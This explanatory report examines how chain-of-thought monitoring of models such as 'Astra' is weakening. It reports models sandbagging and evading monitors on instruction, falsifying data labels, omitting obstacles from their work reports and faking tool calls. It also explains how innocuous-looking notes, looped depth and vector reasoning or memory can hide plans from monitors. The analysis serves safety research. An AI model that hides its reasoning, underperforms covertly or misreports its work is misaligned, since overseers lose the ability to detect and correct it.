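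OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length because long chains of thought are harder for a model to control. Astra's shorter reasoning would otherwise account for part of its higher score.

A model's time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time. Astra's is more than eight times Sol's, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's general ability would have suggested a horizon of five to nine minutes. Even five minutes would be an increase of about 40% in one generation. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. Chain-of-thought monitoring then adds nothing to monitoring actions, because there is no chain of thought to read.

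The sandbagging test shows how the two abilities might affect research. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, they lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor built to detect sandbagging still caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

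The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even when nobody had told the models to hide it. This weakness existed before Astra, but with Sol a specialised monitor could make up for it. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In research tasks, a log of the model's actions would seldom be enough to catch it either.

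Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses. They measure what Astra can do when asked, which may differ from what it tends to do. In a more direct test of its tendencies, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the CoT-only monitor missed some attacks, though it had caught every one when the prompt did not mention monitoring. In the sandbagging test, however, just mentioning the monitor made little difference.

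OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it had to write down. It gave the model a software task and a secret math problem that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve these problems, but a monitor with access to the full record noticed every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference. A person plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the police will read, as long as they write only things like train schedules in it. Written reasoning can likewise serve a forbidden purpose while looking innocent. This objection is especially strong for alignment research. A mathematics problem stands out in a software project, but an agent that wanted a safety method to fail could write pages of sensible analysis about learning rates that an honest agent might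 also write.

### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it behaved better than Sol in most alignment tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its misconduct could also get fewer flags.

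Let r be the share of serious misconduct that the monitor catches. If both models misbehaved equally often, the difference in flags would require

r(Astra) / r(Sol) = 34 / 73 ≈ 0.47.

To explain the whole improvement, the monitor's catch rate would have to fall by more than half, for instance from 80% to 37%. A drop that large seems unlikely for this kind of misconduct, which includes deleting data and disabling monitoring systems, because the commands themselves would often reveal it. At least part of the improvement is probably real.

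Tests of the models' actions support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave both models very hard security problems and placed a decoy target nearby that they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted.

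Apollo nevertheless declined to treat the low rates it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Its testing period was short, and at one high effort setting Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. If Astra also recognises some tests without writing so, its true rate of recognition is higher, and researchers are less able to measure it.

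Better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, but only if it improves enough. The rate of undetected misconduct is

undetected rate = rate of misconduct × share missed.

Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of projects and a monitor misses 10% of those cases. Its successor misbehaves in 1% of projects, but the monitor misses 30% of those cases. Undetected misconduct rises from 0.2% to 0.3% of projects, even though the second model misbehaves half as often. Nobody has measured both rates for research sabotage, so it is unclear whether the change from Sol to Astra made automated research safer.

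### Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon

Other developers report similar difficulties in disclosures collected in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), an audit of what three AI companies publish. Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging compared to past models", though it also says the model's reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has also raised concerns, mainly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

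Claude models' control over their reasoning has not risen steadily. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mythos models usually have more control than Anthropic's smaller Opus models, but with the standard prompt, the early Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model without increasing its control over its reasoning, at least over short periods.

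Nobody can yet rank the three companies' models by monitorability. Davies and Bearman point out that developers rely mostly on private evaluations, have no standard way to measure monitorability, and seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Astra looks worst partly because OpenAI published the most detailed results. Still, the three companies ran into the same problem in the same year despite using different models and training methods, so the causes are probably related.

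### Why monitorability is declining

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary that was supposed to protect the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

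The first reason is a particular problem for automated research. An agent may write a plan in its chain of thought, post a version of it for other agents, and put the same argument in a report. If the developer rewards clear and confident reports, it is training the model on text that closely resembles the model's reasoning, even if no grader reads that reasoning.

Pachocki and 14 co-authors cover the other two reasons in more detail in a study published on 10 November 2026. They distinguish four influences on monitorability and found that better pretraining and some architecture changes increase no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

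They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens) ).

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in six, the perplexity falls to 6. To predict text better, the model has to work out more about what comes next in each pass through its layers, and it can presumably use the same ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

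If pretraining drives silent reasoning, the apparent stability of monitoring in earlier years may have been misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi writes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's figures, though the models came out almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI improved its models mainly by training them to reason at length, which gave monitors more to read. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. The researcher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test data were limited.

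The role of architecture is more contentious. In September, OpenAI said it was quite confident that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater controllability. Korbak wrote at the time that monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. The November study, which he co-wrote, complicates his explanation by connecting architecture with no-CoT capability. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's statement, which was about controllability and did not rule out architecture as a cause of Astra's silent reasoning.

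Reinforcement learning has not had a consistent effect. In December 2025, OpenAI found that it did little harm to monitorability at the scale used at the time. In March 2026, OpenAI's researchers reported that it made models less able to control their reasoning, but Astra became better at this as the training went on. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a training method will remain harmless from one generation of models to the next.

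The finding about model-generated data suggests that control might pass from one model to another. A new model trained on an older model's text may pick up habits that the older one acquired under pressure. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that pretraining data may now include many discussions of how laboratories monitor chains of thought, so a model could learn about monitoring before its developer trains it to reason. The paper argues that the decline was too large for general capability to explain, but it does not establish what else caused it.

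The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the decline in transparency is also connected with the wish to save computing power. A company that answers millions of requests has a strong reason to avoid the "monitorability tax" described earlier.

### What the two measures miss

Pachocki and his co-authors call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both measure what a model can do, but a monitor's success also depends on what the model actually writes. A model that could solve a 30-minute problem without written reasoning may still write its reasoning out.

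Controllability tests also use harmless instructions, such as avoiding a word, and following them may be a different skill from deceiving a monitor. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors. A model could also become better at obeying instructions about its reasoning without becoming more inclined to conceal things there.

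The proxies can also make a model look safer than it is. In the medical experiment described earlier, the models needed their written reasoning but still left out what had influenced them, and neither proxy would detect that omission. Results on competition mathematics may be a poor guide to judgements that a model makes in research without writing them down, which can be as simple as choosing a favourable dataset. The proxies also do not measure the blending of reasoning and communication, which is the first of Pachocki's reasons.

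A misaligned model could also distort the measurements. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable in its coding test, the monitor caught less of its cheating. Telling it to be more monitorable had no clear effect. A model that wanted developers to overestimate their monitors could write candidly in tests, although Astra's failure to become more monitorable on request suggests it could not yet do this well.

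These weaknesses make it hard to use a change in either proxy to estimate how many sabotage attempts monitors would miss. There is still little doubt that Astra is harder to monitor, because it also did worse on the direct tests of monitorability, which have different weaknesses from the proxies.

### A plan dated to March 2028

OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it released Astra. If the no-CoT horizon doubled every six months from 30.9 minutes, it would reach

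30.9 × 2^(18/6) ≈ 247 minutes,

or about four hours. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about 87 minutes. If the true starting point was nine minutes, because Astra had seen some of the problems before, doubling every six months would give 72 minutes. The doubling times are assumptions, and the measure covers only mathematics, so these figures indicate a range of possibilities and not a forecast.

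Even four hours is short compared with the projects OpenAI wants to automate. Its research intern already does some tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and an agent would probably still have to write down much of a long plan. But a few hours of thought could be enough to choose the data, the test and the cut-off for an experiment. The necessity argument would then apply to the overall plan of a research programme but not to most of the individual experiments.

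The decline has continued since Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a serious fault in a researcher. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

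A British test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor is more worrying for a plan in which models monitor one another. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a security simulation, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result may not hold more widely. But it resembles an earlier case in which an Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. By 2028, the automated researcher and its monitors could all be descendants of Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

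Developers may find ways to reverse the trend. OpenAI is studying whether future training runs can undo the rise in controllability and encourage informative reasoning without teaching models to write for the monitor. Pachocki hopes a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help. He also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, which implies that the automated researcher might have to wait for better monitors.

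*Astra is hard to monitor* is much less hopeful. It argues that if capability alone caused the decline, CoT monitoring is unlikely to survive another year unless someone finds a way to improve it. That year would end well before March 2028. The prediction may be too pessimistic, since monitors that also see actions still catch nearly all of the sabotage in several of OpenAI's tests. But those tests mostly involve forbidden actions, and a model can sabotage research without taking any.

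In the meantime, a laboratory could give its most sensitive alignment research to an older model whose reasoning is easier to monitor, and accept slower work. But the older model might also misbehave more. Sol, for example, is easier to monitor than Astra but misbehaved more often in OpenAI's tests.

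## Architectures that reason without text

Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, but it still needs to write out its reasoning when it works on long problems. An architecture built for latent reasoning could remove that need by letting the model carry out many steps in its internal vectors.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through a written token, which holds about 17 bits. A top-layer vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. Developers can get more computation out of the same layers by feeding this vector back to the bottom layer.

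A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, does this before it picks each token. Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning*, explains that it has two opening layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 loops, each token passes through

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers,

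although the model stores only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. On a test of common sense, the benefit largely levelled off after about eight loops, but mathematics and programming gained from more. The model still produces a token after each set of loops, so it can write a chain of thought like any other.

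Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, leaves out the token between reasoning steps. It feeds the top layer's output vector, called a continuous thought, into the bottom layer at the next position in place of a token. The model can produce many continuous thoughts in a row before it returns to text.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives an example in which a model must work out how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, needs to write three 400-page books. A model with an ordinary chain of thought writes out the steps 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 / 20 = 60, while a latent model writes only the answer, 60.

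A looped model has to produce a token after a set number of loops, but a Coconut model can reason without text for as many thoughts as its developer allows. A third design, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, feeds back both the new token and the top-layer vector from the previous step. It writes text at every step, but it can pass results to later steps through the vector instead of the text.

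### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these designs, partly because nobody has settled what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret, such as a written token.

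They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. For a function f,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path through C).

The circuit must be of reasonable size, since an enormous lookup table could make any function look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between one readable point and the next. It counts only operations that must happen in sequence, so a model can do billions of operations in parallel without adding to it.

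For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L · (log T + log D). With K continuous thoughts in a row, it grows in proportion to

K · L · (log T + log D).

A simplified count, in which each layer does one step, shows the difference.

| Design | Steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, one pass per token | 100 |
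| The same layers, looped twice per token | 200 |
| 10,000 continuous thoughts in sequence | 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 |

The real figures are larger, because each layer contains many operations. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give an approximation that puts the depth of a 100-layer transformer, with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of about 131,000 tokens, at roughly 8,600. They found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Looping twice or adding 10,000 thoughts multiplies these figures by the same factors as in the table.

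Counting a model's loops can miss hidden computation that passes through its cache, where a transformer stores intermediate results for use in processing later tokens. If each loop has its own cache, the first loop on a new token can use only first-loop results from earlier tokens. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that if the loops share a cache, the first loop may read what the last loop produced for the previous token. A result can then pass from a late stage back to an early one without becoming text. In the simplified count, a model with two loops and a fully shared cache could add about 100 unseen steps with every token, so 10,000 tokens would again give about a million. Sheffield and colleagues also expect depth to grow with the number of tokens in such a design. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that loops twice, found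 that sharing the cache worsened performance, and released the model with separate caches.

The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over up to 48 steps, passing the draft and some extra vectors from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model is 1.1 times as deep as a comparable ordinary model if people can interpret what passes between the steps, and roughly 48 times as deep if they can't.

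To limit this room for judgement, Sheffield and colleagues look at how a model came to use its tokens. They count a step as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, can still output only those tokens, and has not been modified to use them as a code for something else. This excludes continuous thoughts and invented tokens with no meaning in any human language, but includes text that has become garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts. A low figure means that a long calculation has to pass through the text somewhere, but it does not guarantee that a monitor will understand the text.

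### Experiments on looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests whether extra loops make reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers used two versions of ByteDance's Ouro model, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They ran Ouro with its usual four loops, and also with six and eight.

On five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. On the other three, it included a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the model had relied on this information. The score closely resembles Guan and colleagues' sensitivity score and does not penalise false alarms.

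When the prompt also told the smaller model to conceal its use of the guess, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The other five tasks showed no comparable decline.

Shorter reasoning appeared to explain much of Astra's drop, but it does not explain this one. The chains of thought did not become consistently shorter with more loops, and accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks. Instead, the model treated the guess differently. In one puzzle about matching students to book chapters, the model at four loops referred to the guess 22 times in its reasoning and openly used it as the target. At six loops it referred to the guess six times, mostly to check its own work. At eight loops it never mentioned the guess but gave the same answer.

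That change is worrying for research monitoring, because an agent could likewise present a conclusion it started from as one it reached independently. But the models are tiny by current standards, and they were hiding something because they were told to. Six and eight loops also exceed Ouro's normal setting, so the result may not apply to a model designed to run at those depths.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes through its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under instructions to conceal, it scored 78.75% on average, while the others ranged from 66.22% to 79.25%. Without those instructions, it scored higher than all six. The models differ in training data and abilities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of looping. Still, it is evidence against the idea that looping always makes a model hard to monitor. The two experiments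 are compatible if the harm to monitoring is small with a couple of loops and grows with many more.

### Experiments on continuous thoughts

Ferreira and colleagues studied models that reason in continuous thoughts. They used CODI and SIM-CoT, two successors to Coconut, built on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Both learn from a version of the model that writes out its steps. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each hidden step back into text.

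On school mathematics problems, the model got 25.5% right with no reasoning and 61.9% with written reasoning. The two versions that used latent reasoning got about 56%, so they kept more than four fifths of the gain without writing out their reasoning.

The researchers then ran an intervention test. They gave the models the correct answer as a hint and checked whether monitors could tell when the hint had changed a model's answer. The original models relied on hints at very different rates, so the researchers first trained all of them to use hints more.

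An activation probe on the final answer was the most consistent monitor, whether the model had reasoned in text or in vectors. In mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning could match it, because a model that gave the hinted number as its answer sometimes wrote a calculation that did not lead to that number. Models that reason in vectors write no calculation to check. A monitor trained on text decoded from their vectors made up for this in mathematics but not in everyday question answering, where many arguments can support the same answer.

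Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in their tests depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. This is encouraging for a laboratory monitoring its own latent model, but outside reviewers usually lack that access. The probe also needed labelled examples, which were easy to make because removing a hint takes one extra run. But a laboratory cannot remove an agent's motive from a month-long project to see what the agent would have done without it. Alignment research also resembles the question-answering task more than the mathematics task, because a researcher can defend many designs for the same experiment.

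Probes can also appear to read hidden reasoning when they do not. *When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima) tested a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters, whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop detected the leak perfectly, but so did probes on the input alone and probes on the model before reinforcement learning. The probes had detected a feature of the question, which does not show what the model did with it. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this particular mistake by including the hint in every case the monitor had to judge.

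### What OpenAI has said about Astra's architecture

The Information cited an anonymous source for its report that Astra uses recurrent depth (looping), and OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That comes close to admitting that Astra loops. But in his public statement, Pachocki said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Raschka points out that a model with additional ordinary layers would also fit that description.

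If the statement is accurate, looping by itself is no reason for alarm. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that goes through its second and third layers three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

A looped model that passes data through eight layers, counting repeats, gives no more cause for concern about monitoring than an ordinary eight-layer model. It may even be a little less capable, because repeating a layer adds no new knowledge.

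Raschka thinks Astra probably loops, but he calls the technique an "architectural tweak" and doubts that it does much to hide the chain of thought. In his view, greater capability can explain Astra's shorter reasoning, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less backtracking to write down. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable than Luna.

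The comparison with GPT-4 is less reassuring than it sounds because GPT-4 came out in 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They think the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant reason Astra is harder to monitor.

Doubling the depth may matter a lot. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing. If extra loops worked as well as extra layers, doubling the depth would multiply that length by

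2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2.

They probably don't, and the post says its author and colleagues are not very confident in the 1.3. It also quotes a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one test. The same increase in depth might therefore make a model much better at solving problems silently but only slightly better at deceiving a monitor. The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has asked specialists in circuit complexity about limits on depth. So far they agree that such a limit offers significant protection only if it is very low.

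### Present depth or the option to increase it

Greenblatt worried most about what OpenAI might do next. He agreed that knowing Astra's depth was useful, but said the statement was consistent with a "configurable 'dial'" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research shared the worry that OpenAI had started a race towards ever more recurrent models. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra itself. According to Hashim, some critics think no company should weaken monitorability at all to improve performance, because even a small step erodes the norm.

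Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's present depth matters more than how easily that depth can be increased. A model with 50 layers looped twice is equivalent to one with 100 layers if present depth matters most, but very different if the ease of increasing it does. Making an ordinary model ten times deeper means building and training a new one at great expense. With some looped models, a developer can just run more loops, perhaps after a little further training.

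The evidence that more loops would be worthwhile is mixed. The model that Geiping and colleagues trained could make use of 64 loops, though it had very rarely run that many during training. But the developers of Nanbeige chose two loops because a third improved the model only a little and made training slower and less stable. Larger looped models also seem to use fewer loops. The forum post gives an average of 32 for Geiping's model in training and two for the largest looped model in the literature, which has 20 billion parameters, but these figures come from a summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author. More loops also use computation that the model could instead use to write more tokens.

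However, a few loops can save money. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token and the same number of parameters. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same quality. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use a few loops, but nobody has publicly shown that they would benefit from using hundreds at the scale of Astra.

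Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and get better performance, and whether Astra's silent reasoning was a jump above the trend. OpenAI's later test results suggest there was a jump, but they do not show what caused it. Answering the first question would require results from Astra run with more loops, and a depth figure given as a multiple of GPT-4's is not enough.

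Astra's current depth matters more for judging its work today, but the option to add loops matters more for OpenAI's plan, because the company will presumably build its automated researcher from a later model. If a laboratory can change the number of loops after training, a good monitorability score at two loops is weak evidence about the same model at 20, so the laboratory would have to repeat its tests at every setting it intends to use.

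### What a monitor of research could still read

No experiment has compared these architectures on research work, but their designs suggest what a monitor would lose.

| Architecture | Still readable | Could go unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Reasoning, code, commands, report | Choices that need little thought |
| A few loops per token | The same | Somewhat harder choices |
| Many loops per token | The same kinds of text, perhaps less of it | The design of a whole experiment |
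| Text and vectors fed back together | Ordinary-looking text at every step | Any reasoning the vectors carry instead |
| Continuous thoughts | Code, commands, report | Most of the reasoning between them |
| Memory stored as vectors | What the agent writes in each session | Plans that pass between sessions |

A standard transformer could already choose the bad learning rate in the hypothetical sycophancy experiment without writing down why, and two loops would change little. With many loops, the agent might also choose the test questions, the amount of data and when to stop, all to suit the same conclusion, without writing down how these choices fit together. With continuous thoughts, a reader would have only the code, logs and report.

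An agent that reasons in vectors has to write a readable command to run an experiment. Its later reasoning can still draw on the vectors from before that command, so an unseen chain of reasoning could run through the whole session.

The design that feeds back both text and vectors might be the hardest to recognise as a problem. A laboratory knows it cannot see the reasoning of a model that writes nothing between its actions, but if the model writes fluent sentences, a monitor may treat them as the reasoning even though most of it happened in the vectors. The model might still write informative text out of habit, but it would no longer need to write in order to plan, so AI control would lose a limit it relies on.

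Memory matters because research takes many sessions. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study started each session with only a memory file, which a person could read. If an agent stored vectors instead, it could read them back, continue reasoning and save the result for the next session. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that opaque serial depth then has no fixed limit, because each session can build on the hidden reasoning of the last. Messages between agents raise the same problem. Agents that exchange vectors can coordinate in ways no monitor can read, while messages in text add nothing to opaque serial depth, however long the group works.

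A laboratory would have to rely more on records of what its agents did, but hidden reasoning could also make those records less trustworthy. Greenblatt argues that with extensive latent reasoning, the agents that faked tool calls during the Hugging Face attack could have built an elaborate false account of their actions. The forum post on Astra's architecture suggests that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to plan such an account reliably, but 10 or 20 times might be.

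Researchers may learn to read the vectors. Google DeepMind has found that it can often interpret the vectors DiffusionGemma passes between its steps. However, Sheffield and colleagues expect such methods to work less well on larger models. The Frontier Model Forum considers the harm to monitoring a significant drawback of latent reasoning until interpretability offers comparable insight.

A laboratory that adopted latent reasoning could still require its agents to keep their memories and messages in plain language. An agent could hide its reasoning within a session, but to carry a plan into the next session, it would have to write the plan down, either in plain words or in a code that looked like ordinary notes.

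## Commitments to keep reasoning readable

Laboratories decide what their graders see and how much a model can compute between tokens, so they could promise to keep its reasoning readable. Their clearest promises are about grading, and they have promised much less about architecture, although a change of architecture could do more damage to readability.

### What developers have undertaken

OpenAI's oldest commitment is about training. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki writes that since o1-preview the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process", so that its models have no direct incentive to hide what they intend. The rule is fairly precise because an engineer can check a training run's code to see whether the grader receives the chain of thought. But "strived" allows for failure, and OpenAI has broken the rule by accident in some runs.

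Pachocki made a broader pledge at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level", and would withhold scaling until it could "regain enough confidence". In his essay, he promised to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but did not mention a level of decline.

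The pledge restricts scaling and leaves OpenAI free to choose its architecture. It also covers monitoring in general, not just monitoring of reasoning. In their November study, Pachocki and his co-authors call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, but accept that it may come from watching actions or internal activity. If those methods improved enough, OpenAI could keep the pledge even after its models' reasoning became useless to a reader.

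OpenAI has stricter rules about running its monitors. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. If a team cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity. These rules require a monitor to be running, but they set no standard for how informative the reasoning has to be.

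The Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms in January 2026. Under two of them, developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight. The Forum also recommends that developers publish evaluations of monitorability and treat it as a key safety feature. It adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, future research might show that process supervision, which rewards good steps of reasoning, makes models safer overall, even if it makes them harder to monitor.

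The Forum's example of a good decision is an easy one: a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Developers are more likely to struggle with a change that makes a model much more capable but its reasoning moderately less legible, and the brief gives no guidance for that case.

Anthropic has said that keeping its models highly monitorable is critical, and it changed its training after 2025 to make their reasoning more faithful. Neither the stated aim nor the past change prevents Anthropic from changing course. Davies and Bearman quote an October 2026 statement on architecture in which Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share information with external evaluators if it was "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. Anthropic also warned of a high risk of leaks.

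Google DeepMind's safety team has described similar aims. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write of a "tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving, and they think their own research helped bring this consensus about. They have also developed a framework for deciding when a developer can train the chain of thought without much harm to its legibility, so they do not seem to favour an absolute ban on such training.

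Shah and Farquhar are also preparing for the loss of monitorability, and expect to rely on AI control next. Without readable reasoning, control would no longer limit what a model can plan without being observed.

| Developer and date | Undertaking | Covers | Exceptions | Who can check | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since o1-preview | "Not supervising the reasoning process" | Training | OpenAI has "strived" to keep the rule | OpenAI | Not fully, because of accidental grading |
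| OpenAI (Pachocki), September 2026 | Withhold scaling if monitoring degrades "beyond a certain level" | Scaling | Level not stated | OpenAI | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice" | Training | "All else equal" | No checker named | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Prefer architectures that need text for long reasoning | Architecture | "All else equal"; lapses if interpretability catches up | No checker named | Disputed since Astra |
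| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Keep models highly monitorable | Training | An aim, with no rule attached | METR, in part | Grading pressure reported again in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | "Generally seek" to tell evaluators about architecture | Disclosure | Only if "highly relevant" | The evaluators | Too recent to judge |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | May show outsiders raw reasoning | Disclosure | Only if proportionate to a specific purpose | Outsiders given access | Too recent to judge |

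### Precise about grading, vague about architecture

Every transformer does some reasoning without text, so a rule on architecture has to set a limit on how much is allowed, unlike a rule on whether a grader sees the reasoning. The Forum's norm sets no limit, so people can disagree about whether a model with twice GPT-4's depth complies.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Many researchers did see such a red line, but none of the commitments in the table forbids recurrent depth. The closest is a preference that other considerations can override. Pachocki replied that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later, but his reply did not commit the company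 to a limit either.

None of these commitments sets a threshold for monitorability. OpenAI's monitoring rules include numbers, such as the 30 minutes, but these concern how quickly people respond. The capability limits that Pachocki proposed in November might include a number for when developers should stop, but they would not specify how monitorable a model must be before developers continue.

Outsiders could test a pledge only if it specified an evaluation, a monitor, a limit on how long the model may reason and a minimum score. For example, a company might promise not to train a more capable model while a named monitor catches less than 80% of sabotage in a named test. Without these details, a company can wait until it has seen the results to decide how much degradation is too much.

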